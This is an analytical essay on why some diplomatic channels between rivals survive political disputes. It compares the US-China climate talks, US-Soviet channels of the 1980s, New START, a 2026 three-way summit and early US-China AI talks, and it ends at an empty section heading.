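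### What the suspension cost

Official meetings stopped for just over three months, but the working group first met about 16 months late. The suspension caused only part of that delay, since the group had already been slow to start and the balloon incident held it up separately. Still, the suspension set the work back by more than three months, because officials who had spent most of a year preparing a meeting had to arrange it again in a worse atmosphere.

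Because the group had never met, it is hard to know whether its meetings would have been useful or just an exchange of presentations. Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society, who had lobbied for the group, told Climate Home News that it would let technical specialists show each other how to cut methane or sell electric cars faster. Tsang observed that it had produced nothing concrete before the break.

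The clearest commitment with a deadline was China's methane plan, due before the Egyptian summit in November 2022. Xie said that month that it was nearly finished. China published it on 7 November 2023, the last day of the talks at Sunnylands, a year late and without a target for total methane emissions. China did not need American permission to publish the plan, and the three-month suspension of talks does not explain the delay. The government may have held the plan back to have something to announce alongside the Americans, in which case the talks gave it a reason to put off work it could have started alone.

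The break may also have ended joint US-Chinese pressure on other countries. According to Knickmeyer and colleagues, diplomats credit Obama and Xi's November 2014 climate deal with opening the way to the Paris Agreement, and the two countries' Glasgow declaration helped that summit reach its own agreement. They issued no such declaration before the Egyptian summit. Podesta, then outside government, told E&E News that negotiation would be "all that much more difficult" without serious dialogue between the two largest emitters.

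Nearly 200 countries still agreed in Egypt to set up a fund for poorer countries hit by climate disasters (South China Morning Post's *COP 27*), but they made much less progress on cutting emissions. A year later, after Sunnylands, the Dubai summit adopted the goal of tripling renewable capacity and called for 2035 targets that covered whole economies and all gases, much as Kerry and Xie had proposed. The joint push seems to have helped, but comparing the summits doesn't show how much the two powers contributed, because the summits had different hosts and agendas and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sent many governments looking for gas in 2022.

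The climate talks were safer to suspend than the military ones because climate problems hardly ever require emergency communication. An unexplained missile launch might require a call between capitals within minutes, but a rise in methane does not.

### Laws and power stations during the break

On 7 August 2022, two days after China suspended the talks, the US Senate passed the largest climate law in American history, which offered roughly $370 billion for clean energy and related measures. In September the Senate tightened American climate policy by approving the Kigali Amendment, a treaty to phase down the powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. In the same vote, senators disputed China's status under the treaty by attaching a declaration that it should not count as a developing country.

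China had 1,025 gigawatts of solar, wind and hydroelectric capacity in 2021, or 43% of its total generating capacity, S&P Global reported. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar and wind farms produce their full output only part of the time.) China's energy agency and the International Energy Agency give these figures for the years around the break:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
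|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar capacity that China added | 102 GW | 125 GW | 293 GW |
| Change in China's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions | | −0.2% | about +5% |
| Change in US energy-related carbon dioxide emissions | | +0.8% | about −4% |

China kept building renewable power after the talks stopped, as several experts had expected. Alex Hackbarth of E3G told Climate Home News in August 2022 that both countries were already acting outside the talks, out of national interest. But these figures can't show that the talks were useless. Companies that finished solar farms in the autumn of 2022 had planned them well before Pelosi went to Taiwan. China's emissions also grew fastest in 2023, after the talks resumed, but the talks didn't cause that growth. It happened largely because the economy reopened after the pandemic and a drought reduced hydroelectric power.

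Even a worthwhile effect would be too small to detect in the data. If the talks would have lowered China's emissions by half a percent, for example, that would be about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This is more than some European countries emit, but yearly changes of several percent in China's emissions would hide it. Much of the joint work also concerned methane and forests, which are not included in figures for solar panels or for carbon dioxide from energy.

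The United States added roughly 25 to 35 gigawatts of wind and solar a year, far less than China, and it built less in 2022 than in 2021. The American solar industry blamed part of its slowdown on a trade investigation into panels made in South-East Asia with Chinese parts, and on customs officers who held back panels under the Xinjiang law. These disputes over trade and Xinjiang probably delayed American emissions cuts in 2022 more than the suspension of the climate talks did.

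### The case for competing instead

Some critics thought Washington should not have sought these talks. In *Competition with China Can Save the Planet*, published over a year before the suspension, Erickson and Collins (2021) predicted that China would make climate cooperation depend on other issues. China burned over four billion tonnes of coal a year, half the world's total, and in 2020 it added about 30 gigawatts of coal power while the rest of the world closed 17. Erickson and Collins argued that countries asking China for cuts would be "supplicants", and that China would demand concessions first, perhaps silence about its conduct in the South China Sea, and then fail to deliver.

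One proposal is for the United States and other rich democracies to tax goods according to the emissions from producing them. Chinese exporters that rely on coal would become less competitive, which would give Beijing an economic reason to cut emissions. China could not cancel such a tax in protest against a visit to Taiwan. The tax is also a form of linkage, since it makes access to markets depend on emissions. But it links trade to the pollution that trade causes, whereas China linked climate talks to an unrelated dispute.

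Erickson and Collins were right that China would not keep the talks separate from political disputes. Their warning about concessions has less support. Pershing described subjects the talks avoided, which is the kind of silence they feared, but Congress still passed the Xinjiang law, and China resumed the talks without winning any visible change on Taiwan.

Erickson and Collins also underestimated what China would do without foreign pressure. In their reply to critics in *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?*, they calculated that replacing a tenth of China's coal plants with solar power could take more than 1.5 times all the solar capacity it had built so far. "Only true leverage", they wrote, could make Beijing attempt this. China added that much solar within about three years, with no American carbon tax, because it wanted cheap power and a dominant export industry. Erickson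 and Collins have a better case on coal, because China kept approving new coal plants and much of the new solar power met extra demand.

The European Union provides a partial test of their remedy. In January 2026 it began charging for the emissions in imported steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods, with a discount for any carbon price already paid abroad. China had extended its own carbon market to those three industries in 2025. The coming European charge gave China a reason to do so, since it would rather collect the money itself. But a border charge applies only to exports, and most of China's emissions come from producing goods and power for use at home.

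Geall, Peters and colleagues replied in *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?* (2021) that confrontation tends to fail. At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, Western governments thought they could push China into a last-minute deal, and the talks collapsed. The reply also describes disagreement inside the Chinese state, where environmental inspectors publicly criticised the national energy agency in January 2021 for failing to bring coal power into line with government guidelines. Officials like these might find foreign cooperation useful, though Erickson and Collins say pressure would strengthen them too. Poorer countries would also be hard to persuade to accept a tax, because the United States and Europe have produced almost half of all carbon dioxide emitted since 1850, and China 12%.

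A less confrontational version of the argument relies on competition without coercing China. During the suspension, Colgan and Miller (2022) wrote in *The rewards of rivalry* that competition between the two powers could help the climate. A contributor to ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Approach Climate Diplomacy with China?* hoped for a "race to the top" in clean energy and in finance for other countries, within a wider international framework. Batteries and solar panels are the best example, because each government wants its own firms to dominate the market and every buyer benefits from the resulting lower prices.

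Competition works well when companies can sell products that cut emissions. It does much less about gases such as nitrous oxide from chemical plants, which is often cheap to destroy but earns the plant's owner nothing when destroyed. The working group took up industrial nitrous oxide in May 2024, along with better systems for measuring methane, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. Each country can regulate its own plants, but it will want to know that its rival's figures are honest before accepting a cost that the rival might avoid. UN climate decisions also need consensus, which a country cannot secure by building more solar panels. On this evidence, climate talks between the two powers are worth having for a limited set of tasks, but it would be a mistake for either to make major political concessions to keep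 them.

### Why the talks ended in 2025

The joint work ended when the American government no longer wanted it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). That month Trump also decided to leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the UN climate convention, the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate. The list came from a general review he had ordered a year earlier (Scientific American). *Trump Pulls Out of Global Climate Agreement* (Sengupta and Friedman, 2026) quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, complaining of "progressive ideology" and a "sprawling architecture of global governance".

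Trump said in 2025 that the United States would not sabotage its own industries while China polluted with impunity. This complaint concerns who should bear the cost of cutting emissions, which is the subject of the talks. The US withdrawal was not a response to a dispute over Taiwan or human rights, and a government trying to punish China is unlikely to have left dozens of unrelated organisations at the same time.

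Later events also count against linkage. Wang had warned that bad relations would end climate cooperation, but cooperation did not resume when relations at the top improved. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that their September meeting advanced arrangements for trade and investment and launched a dialogue on AI. Neither government has announced a meeting of the climate working group since Trump took office.

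The change of policy did more damage than China's suspension had done, because it extended to American law. In July 2025 Congress cut back many of the clean energy tax credits it had passed in August 2022. The Biden administration had set a 2035 target, as agreed at Sunnylands, but its successor abandoned it. In September 2025 China announced its own target, a cut of 7% to 10% from peak emissions, covering the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. Most outside analysts thought this too weak for the Paris temperature goals, which the two countries had also promised at Sunnylands to respect. Kerry said at Chatham House (2025) that autumn that China "enjoys newfound freedom from scrutiny" with the United States gone.

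In November 2026 the United States officially stayed away from the UN climate summit, held in Antalya, Turkey, for the second year running. Countries there failed to agree on the main text. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). China expressed deep disappointment and urged countries to keep faith in the process (Global Times, *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal*, 2026). A joint American and Chinese position might have helped, as it seemed to in Glasgow and Dubai, but the countries that rejected the draft wanted a stronger one, which Beijing might not have supported either.

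American governors and members of Congress went to Antalya, where they promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Biden rejoined the agreement within weeks of taking office in 2021. Rejoining may be harder next time, because only members of the 1992 UN climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, and the American exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations (2026), in *United States of America*). Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention using the Senate's 1992 approval or would need a new two-thirds vote.

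## Channels that kept working when relations broke down

Some channels between rivals have lasted through far worse disputes than the one over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Between 1980 and 1985, Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, Poland's government imposed martial law, and a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The main US-Soviet missile negotiations stopped for about 15 months, but several smaller channels stayed open, and one produced a new agreement. A retrospective from PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, describes all the US-Soviet arms control negotiations of the time as terminated or suspended, which is right about the missile negotiations but not the smaller channels.

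| Channel | What happened, 1980 to 1985 | Quarrel that affected it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on medium-range missiles | Stopped from November 1983 to March 1985 | New American missiles in Europe |
| START, on long-range missiles | Stopped from December 1983 to March 1985 | The same missiles |
| Vienna talks on conventional forces in Europe | Stopped from December 1983 to March 1984 | The same missiles |
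| Agreements on space, energy, and science and technology | Lapsed in 1982 | Martial law in Poland |
| Agreement on transport | The United States declined to renew it in 1983 | The Korean airliner |
| Yearly naval reviews of incidents at sea | Took place on schedule until 1984; the 1985 review fell through | A Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer |
| Hotline | Stayed open; the two sides agreed on an upgrade in 1984 | None |
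| SALT compliance commission | Went on meeting | None |
| Consultations on nuclear proliferation | Took place regularly from late 1982 | None |
| Satellite search and rescue | Began work in 1982 | None |

### The Korean airliner

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory on its way to Seoul. All 269 people on board died, including a US congressman. Church's *Turning on the Heat* reported that American officials considered about 30 ways to retaliate, including a broad break in negotiations, and rejected nearly all of them. The Pentagon wanted to leave at least the Vienna talks on conventional forces, but the White House refused.

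In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 102*, Reagan ended the transport agreement, suspended talks on new consulates and cultural exchanges, and asked other countries to stop flights by the Soviet airline. He did not include arms talks among these measures. The directive also sought to halt other countries' discussions with Soviet aviation officials, but only those that were "non-safety related". Reagan's sanctions therefore left room for work on the danger to air travel that had just killed 269 people.

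The negotiators on medium-range missiles, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, were back in Geneva within a week. Kvitsinsky told reporters that the airliner was "not pertinent" to the missile talks. On 21 September Reagan announced that Nitze had new proposals to present, and said that one of his first decisions after the attack had been to keep seeking arms agreements (Reagan Library, 1983).

The insulation was partly deliberate, but Reagan also needed these talks to keep the missile deployment in Europe on track. He had the same need during the Polish crisis, when START was the only nuclear negotiation he delayed.

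Another good reason for restraint was that the attack was largely a terrible mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet* reported that American intelligence had quickly concluded in 1983 that the Soviets did not know the plane was civilian, although Reagan was telling the public that they must have known. In terms of the repeated games described earlier, the attack was at least partly a false alarm, and breaking off the missile talks over it would have raised the danger of nuclear war.

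### The walkout of November 1983

The attack on the airliner had little to do with the Soviet Union's departure from the missile talks less than three months later. A White House statement of 11 October, also in the Reagan Library (1983), noted that the Soviets had not asked for a recess in either set of nuclear talks. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, threatened to leave if the United States began putting its new missiles in Western Europe on schedule. On 22 November the West German parliament voted 286 to 226 to accept them. The next day Kvitsinsky ended the talks at a 25-minute meeting, according to TIME's *A Soviet Walkout*. In a statement, Andropov blamed the United States for having "torpedoed" any chance of agreement on nuclear arms in Europe, and Moscow made removal of the missiles its condition for returning.

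The two sides had fallen out over the subject of the talks themselves, and insulating talks from other disputes cannot prevent that. The Soviet leaders had made their threat in public to frighten West European voters. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that when this failed, after the West German vote, they had to carry out the threat or lose credibility.

The dispute over medium-range missiles then spread to the talks on long-range ones. Edward Rowny, the American negotiator at START, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, said there would be no more sessions until the medium-range problem was solved. The linkage was fairly substantive. A missile in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, so Moscow saw little difference between it and a long-range missile in Montana.

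Neither side reduced the nuclear danger while the arms talks were suspended. The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* records that new American missiles became operational in Britain and Sicily, and that in May 1984 the Soviets said they had moved more missile submarines near the American coast and would deploy more medium-range missiles.

### What each side gave up to return

By mid-1984 the walkout had failed to stop the missiles, and Moscow was newly worried about Reagan's research programme on defences in space, which might one day shoot down Soviet missiles. On 29 June the Soviets proposed talks on space weapons alone. Washington wanted to link them to talks on cutting nuclear arms, and Moscow rejected the link two days later.

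Each government favoured linkage when it expected to benefit, and their positions had largely reversed by the time George Shultz, the US secretary of state, met Gromyko in Geneva in January 1985. Gromyko wanted to deal with space and nuclear weapons together. According to the Office of the Historian's summary, Reagan instructed Shultz to avoid talks on space alone and to keep long-range and medium-range missiles separate in substance.

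The Los Angeles Times' *Full-Scale Arms Talks to Resume* (1985) observed that each side had in effect agreed to do something it had vowed never to do. The Soviets returned to negotiations although American missiles were still in Europe and more were arriving. The Americans agreed to discuss space defences, although officials said flatly that they would accept no limits on the research. A Soviet spokesman denied any reversal, saying these would be completely new talks, while the Americans said the mandate was the same as before. Each description was useful at home, and the two sides did not have to agree on which was correct.

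The new talks opened on 12 March 1985, in three groups, on long-range missiles, medium-range missiles and space. The two sides had promised to resolve all the questions "in their interrelationship". This promise had brought Moscow back to negotiations, but it soon became an obstacle. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on huge cuts, but Gorbachev would not accept them without limits on space defences, and Reagan would not accept the limits. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to settle medium-range missiles separately, and that December the two leaders signed the first big agreement, a treaty abolishing those missiles.

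### The hotline

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. Operators sent typed messages, each side in its own language, rather than using the red telephone shown in films, and they tested the line every hour. Writing gave leaders time to think and translators time to be accurate.

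In May 1983 Reagan proposed adding a fax link to the Washington-Moscow hotline. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists four rounds of negotiation, in August 1983 and in January, April and July 1984. The Soviet downing of a Korean airliner and the Soviet walkout from the missile talks both came between the first and second rounds, and neither stopped the work. The two governments signed the agreement on 17 July 1984, while the missile talks were still suspended. Reagan said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1984) that leaders would now be able to send maps and pictures. If a submarine were in trouble near the other side's coast, for example, sending a map would be much faster than sending a description. The new equipment began working in 1986.

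The hotline between Washington and Moscow is one of the easiest forms of cooperation to maintain. It requires no travel or public meetings, and a government that shut it down would gain nothing and endanger itself. It is also useful during disputes, as when Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The hotline can do less than its reputation suggests. After the airliner attack, a U.S. State Department strategy paper, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume IV*, argued that better communications could well have been used in the incident and urged new links beyond the hotline upgrade. The 1984 agreement covered only the hotline, and a faster line between the leaders would probably not have saved the plane. The Soviet chief of staff said that a regional commander had given the order, and Andropov seems not to have known. In October 1985 the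 United States, the Soviet Union and Japan confirmed an air safety accord that dealt with air traffic controllers, who could have helped. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) described the accord as meant to avoid another such incident.

A hotline also doesn't help a leader who doesn't know there is anything to ask about. In November 1983, some Soviet forces went on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. American leaders learned only afterwards how worried Soviet leaders may have been.

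### Incidents at sea

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often steered at each other to force the other to turn away, and several collided. In May 1972 the two navies signed an agreement in Moscow that set rules for how captains should behave near each other. They were not to aim guns or missiles in mock attacks, for instance, or shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge. Each navy sent its complaints through the naval attachés, and admirals from both sides met once a year to review them all.

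Before the first review meeting between the US and Soviet navies, in 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his delegation to take no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians could be right (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). The reviews changed how both sides operated. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1983 that when a kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. The Americans also changed how their planes approached Soviet bombers.

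The closest test of the IncSea agreement came in spring 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy counted eight Soviet violations in April alone, around one American ship in the Barents Sea, and its chief considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) credits a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, with the argument that prevailed. Cifrino argued that postponing might let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement and that it had to be renegotiated. The review was also where the Americans could complain about the violations, which was another reason not to postpone it.

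The Americans attended the meeting but refused the usual lavish outings. The Soviet officers were annoyed and repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. For the next few years the two sides kept meeting, but with less entertainment. Earlier Soviet delegations had toured New York, but the admirals who visited in 1981 were taken to the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in Virginia.

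After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the Soviets stopped. An American admiral found the Soviets very conciliatory at the agreement's 1984 review.

In 1985 a dispute over social events disrupted the two navies' annual review. That March a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, and Moscow neither apologised nor paid compensation. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, cut the social events from that year's review, and the Soviets then cancelled their visit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, it was the first review that the two navies had not held on schedule. Since 1980 Washington had been able to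 protest with a small snub without serious consequences, and Weinberger presumably expected this to work again.

Winkler quotes a plausible explanation for this from an American delegate, Captain Edward Melanson. The Americans saw the agreement as technical, but for the Soviet Navy it was also a mark of status, because no other Soviet service dealt directly with the US Navy. The dinners were therefore part of the reason the Soviets attended.

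The INCSEA rules did not depend on any one meeting. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were still well down. The review meetings also resumed, and the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records one in Moscow in June 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea. The US-China maritime talks had no comparable rules, so less remained when China cancelled them.

### The compliance commission and the proliferation talks

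In 1972 the first SALT agreements set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva at least twice a year to deal with doubts about compliance. One side described what its satellites had seen, and the other explained it or changed what it was doing. For example, when the Soviets complained that American shelters over missile silos blocked the view from space, the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviets admitted, before the Americans had raised the matter, that they were late in dismantling some old launchers.

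The commission went on meeting after the 1983 walkout, and in June 1985 it agreed on a rule about using air defences at missile-defence test sites. But it could not settle the largest dispute of the period, over a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Americans said the radar broke the treaty on missile defences, and the Soviets denied it until 1989. Weinberger thought the commission helped Moscow cover up its violations. The radar dispute gave some support to his view, but both governments were also making accusations in public, and a private meeting of specialists was the only place where either could easily back down.

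No treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to consult each other on nuclear proliferation, and no permanent commission ran the consultations. From late 1982, senior officials for nuclear affairs met about twice a year to discuss inspections of civilian reactors, export controls and countries that might be trying to build a bomb. Neither power wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and on this subject each usually had more to fear from a third country than from the other. In 1977, while the two were quarrelling over the Horn of Africa, Moscow told Washington about an apparent nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and joint pressure helped stop South Africa from using it.

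The talks also carried very little political risk, because few people knew about them and neither side had to give up a weapon. The same officials probably could not have agreed about their own arsenals.

### Search and rescue from space

In 1979 the United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union agreed to build a satellite system to find crashed planes and ships in distress by locating their radio beacons. As a satellite passes over a beacon, the frequency it receives drops, as a siren's pitch does when an ambulance goes by. A ground station uses that change to work out the beacon's position and alerts the nearest rescue centre.

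The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in the Cospas-Sarsat search-and-rescue system in June 1982, while it was still under US sanctions over Poland. That September the satellite detected a distress signal from a light aircraft that had crashed in western Canada, and rescuers reached the three people on board. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and France signed a further agreement on the system in October 1984, while US-Soviet missile talks were suspended.

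The satellite rescue system's design protected it from quarrels between its members. The Soviet Union and the United States each supplied their own satellites, and the American ones carried Canadian and French instruments. All the satellites used a common radio standard, so neither superpower had to give the other its technology or wait for a joint mission. If the United States had left in protest, Soviet satellites would still have relayed American distress signals, and the only effect would have been slower rescues.

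### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox was one of the most successful joint efforts of the two superpowers. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine over the next two decades. The United States paid for much of the work in western and central Africa, and an American, Donald Henderson, led the worldwide campaign from 1967. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, during the country's war with Ethiopia, which alarmed Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

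The United States and the Soviet Union hardly needed to negotiate with each other over smallpox eradication, because each gave money, vaccine or people to the WHO, which did the planning. Their rivalry may even have helped, since both wanted credit in newly independent countries.

The campaign did not, however, stop either state from secretly adding to the danger. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, his government was producing smallpox as a weapon at the same time. Eradication made that weapon more effective because countries then stopped vaccinating.

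### The space agreement that lapsed

Nixon signed an agreement on cooperation in space at the same 1972 summit that produced the naval one. It led to the joint flight of 1975 and set up working groups in which NASA and Soviet scientists met regularly. Carter renewed it in 1977. Reagan let it expire in May 1982 as part of his response to martial law in Poland.

American and Soviet scientists continued some of their joint work in space. In December 1983, a few weeks after the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks, a Soviet satellite carried American biology experiments into orbit. But the two governments had stopped planning anything as large as another joint flight, and they did not sign a new space agreement until 1987.

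### Why some channels lasted

People who study these cases usually credit one or more of six features. All six are plausible, and all six have exceptions.

| Feature | A survivor without it | A failure that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | Proliferation consultations | New START inspections, which Russia refused from 2022 |
| Standing body | The hotline | The working groups on space |
| Specialists in charge | The hotline, which serves heads of government | The space agreement |
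| Little publicity | Smallpox eradication | New START's commission, which met in private |
| Equal benefit | Smallpox eradication, which mostly helped poorer countries | New START, with equal limits for both sides |
| Multilateral cover | Incidents at sea | Arctic research after 2022 |

The Arctic case is a serious problem for the view that low-profile scientific cooperation survives political disputes. Williams and Marquant (2025) report that hundreds of international and bilateral projects in the Arctic stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many were scientific projects on subjects that matter to every country in the region, such as sea ice and wildlife. Specialists ran them with little publicity and often with many partners.

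The lists of features are also skewed by how people choose the cases. Writers on cooperation between enemies usually cite smallpox and the hotline but rarely mention the agreement on transport. A fairer sample is the set of eleven agreements on joint work in science, health and similar fields that Washington and Moscow signed between 1972 and 1974. By the end of 1983, four had lapsed and the other seven were still in force, though with much less activity.

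Whether an agreement renewed automatically seems to have mattered more than most of the six features. Both governments had to agree to extend the space agreement, so Reagan could end it by doing nothing. The health and environment agreements, from the same week in May 1972, renewed automatically unless one side gave notice, and they survived 1982. The naval agreement also renewed automatically. The US-China science agreement had to be actively extended, and it lapsed in 2024 while the two sides were still talking.

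A channel is also more likely to survive a dispute if governments can use it to pursue that dispute. Cifrino argued in 1980 that the Americans needed the naval review because they were angry. The hotline and the SALT commission were also useful to an angry government. A joint space flight did not serve that purpose because it mainly showed that relations were good, which was awkward after the crackdown in Poland.

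Both explanations are tentative because they rest on only about a dozen cases, and a determined search could find a pattern in any set that small. They also don't account well for a government that stops a channel precisely because its rival values it, as Russia did with New START.

### The suspension and end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It let each side inspect the other's bases and required a commission of specialists to meet twice a year.

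The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. The commission, which had last met in October 2021, was due to discuss the inspections in Cairo in November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting the day before it was to begin. Bugos (2022), in *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*, reported that Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, cited both technical reasons and the war in Ukraine, and said that arms control was not "immune" to world events.

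In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. He alleged that the West had helped Ukraine carry out recent attacks on Russian bomber bases, and said it would be absurd to let Americans inspect them. The war therefore had some real connection to the inspections. CSIS's *The Uncertain Future of U.S.-Russia Arms Control* describes the suspension as a cruder attempt to make the United States and its allies choose between arms control and supporting Ukraine. If so, it failed, because they kept arming Ukraine.

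Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty ran out, and would still give notice of missile test launches under a separate agreement from 1988. It therefore kept the commitments that demanded little of it and stopped those that gave Washington the most information about its forces. Without inspections or Russian data, American officials could not be sure that Russia was keeping to the limits. They judged in January 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, but had not exceeded it by a large amount. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* cites an earlier State Department report that put the American count at 1,419, well below the limit.

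Washington had also been unwilling at first to separate nuclear talks from the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain*, an official told the New York Times in June 2022 that it was "almost impossible to imagine" how the nuclear dialogue could resume after the United States broke it off over the invasion. A year later, the Biden administration offered nuclear talks separate from the war. Moscow refused, arguing that the two countries could not discuss arms control while the West was trying to defeat Russia. Nixon had made much the same argument to his cabinet in 1969.

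The treaty expired in February 2026. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no agreement on the offer before the treaty expired. Trump wanted a "new, improved and modernized" treaty that would include China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The war in Ukraine had stopped the inspections and made it harder to negotiate a successor, but the disagreement over China was about arms control itself.

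### The three-way meeting of November 2026

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 at the first summit of the three countries. In the last of the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

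Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The United States, Russia and China repeated the statement with Britain and France in January 2022. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use, so the statement has not restrained anyone much.

If the dialogue happens, it will be new. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders gave no timetable and did not mention talks on reducing arsenals. China has always refused three-way reductions. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Wang Yi said officials would keep coordinating at working level, but the declaration sets up no commission and names nobody to lead the dialogue. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that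 the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

The leaders promised to hold talks while Russia was still at war in Ukraine, which the declaration does not mention. The war did not prevent the promise, but the promise is only weak evidence that the talks would survive a new dispute, since they have not begun.

Washington and Moscow managed to discuss proliferation even when their relations were at their worst in the 1980s, because both wanted to keep new countries from getting the bomb. That record makes it look like the most promising subject, but Russia's interests have since become more mixed. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme, while North Korea was supplying Russia with shells for the war in Ukraine.

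## The US-China AI talks of 2024 to 2026

The US-China talks on AI have few of the features that seem to have protected older channels. No treaty obliges the two governments to discuss AI, no permanent commission prepares the work, and every meeting makes the news. The talks are also new. Between May 2024 and September 2026, the two governments held one meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva, and one session on AI during trade negotiations in New York.

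### Geneva and the two years after it

In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first AI talks, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that their controls on technology exports were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation protested against those controls anyway, according to Beijing's account, while the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The two sides set no date for another meeting.

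Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a "mismatch". The US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while the Chinese wanted something closer to the old climate talks, which were partly technical and partly a "cooperation pillar" for the whole relationship. China suspended the climate talks when the relationship worsened, so AI talks on that model could be vulnerable too.

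China halted the nuclear talks in July 2024 but did not suspend the AI talks. In late August, Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed in Beijing to arrange a second round on AI at a suitable time. The round never took place. Biden had already dropped out of the presidential election when they met, so Chinese officials may have preferred to wait for his successor. The next administration had little interest in the subject at first. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. By April, the two countries were charging each other tariffs of more than 100%. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a "two year freeze" in direct talks on AI safety. The trade war probably prolonged the freeze, but the talks had already lapsed, and the change of government in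 Washington seems the better explanation.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement before the freeze. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had made this commitment about its own weapons in 2022, but China had not. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva meeting with leading to a later agreement, presumably this one. If so, one unsatisfactory meeting helped to produce a Chinese commitment on nuclear weapons four months after China had stopped formal talks about them. But the commitment was easy to make, because neither government was known to want a computer to decide on nuclear war, and the statement included no way for either to check what the other had built.

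### New talks, run by the trade negotiators

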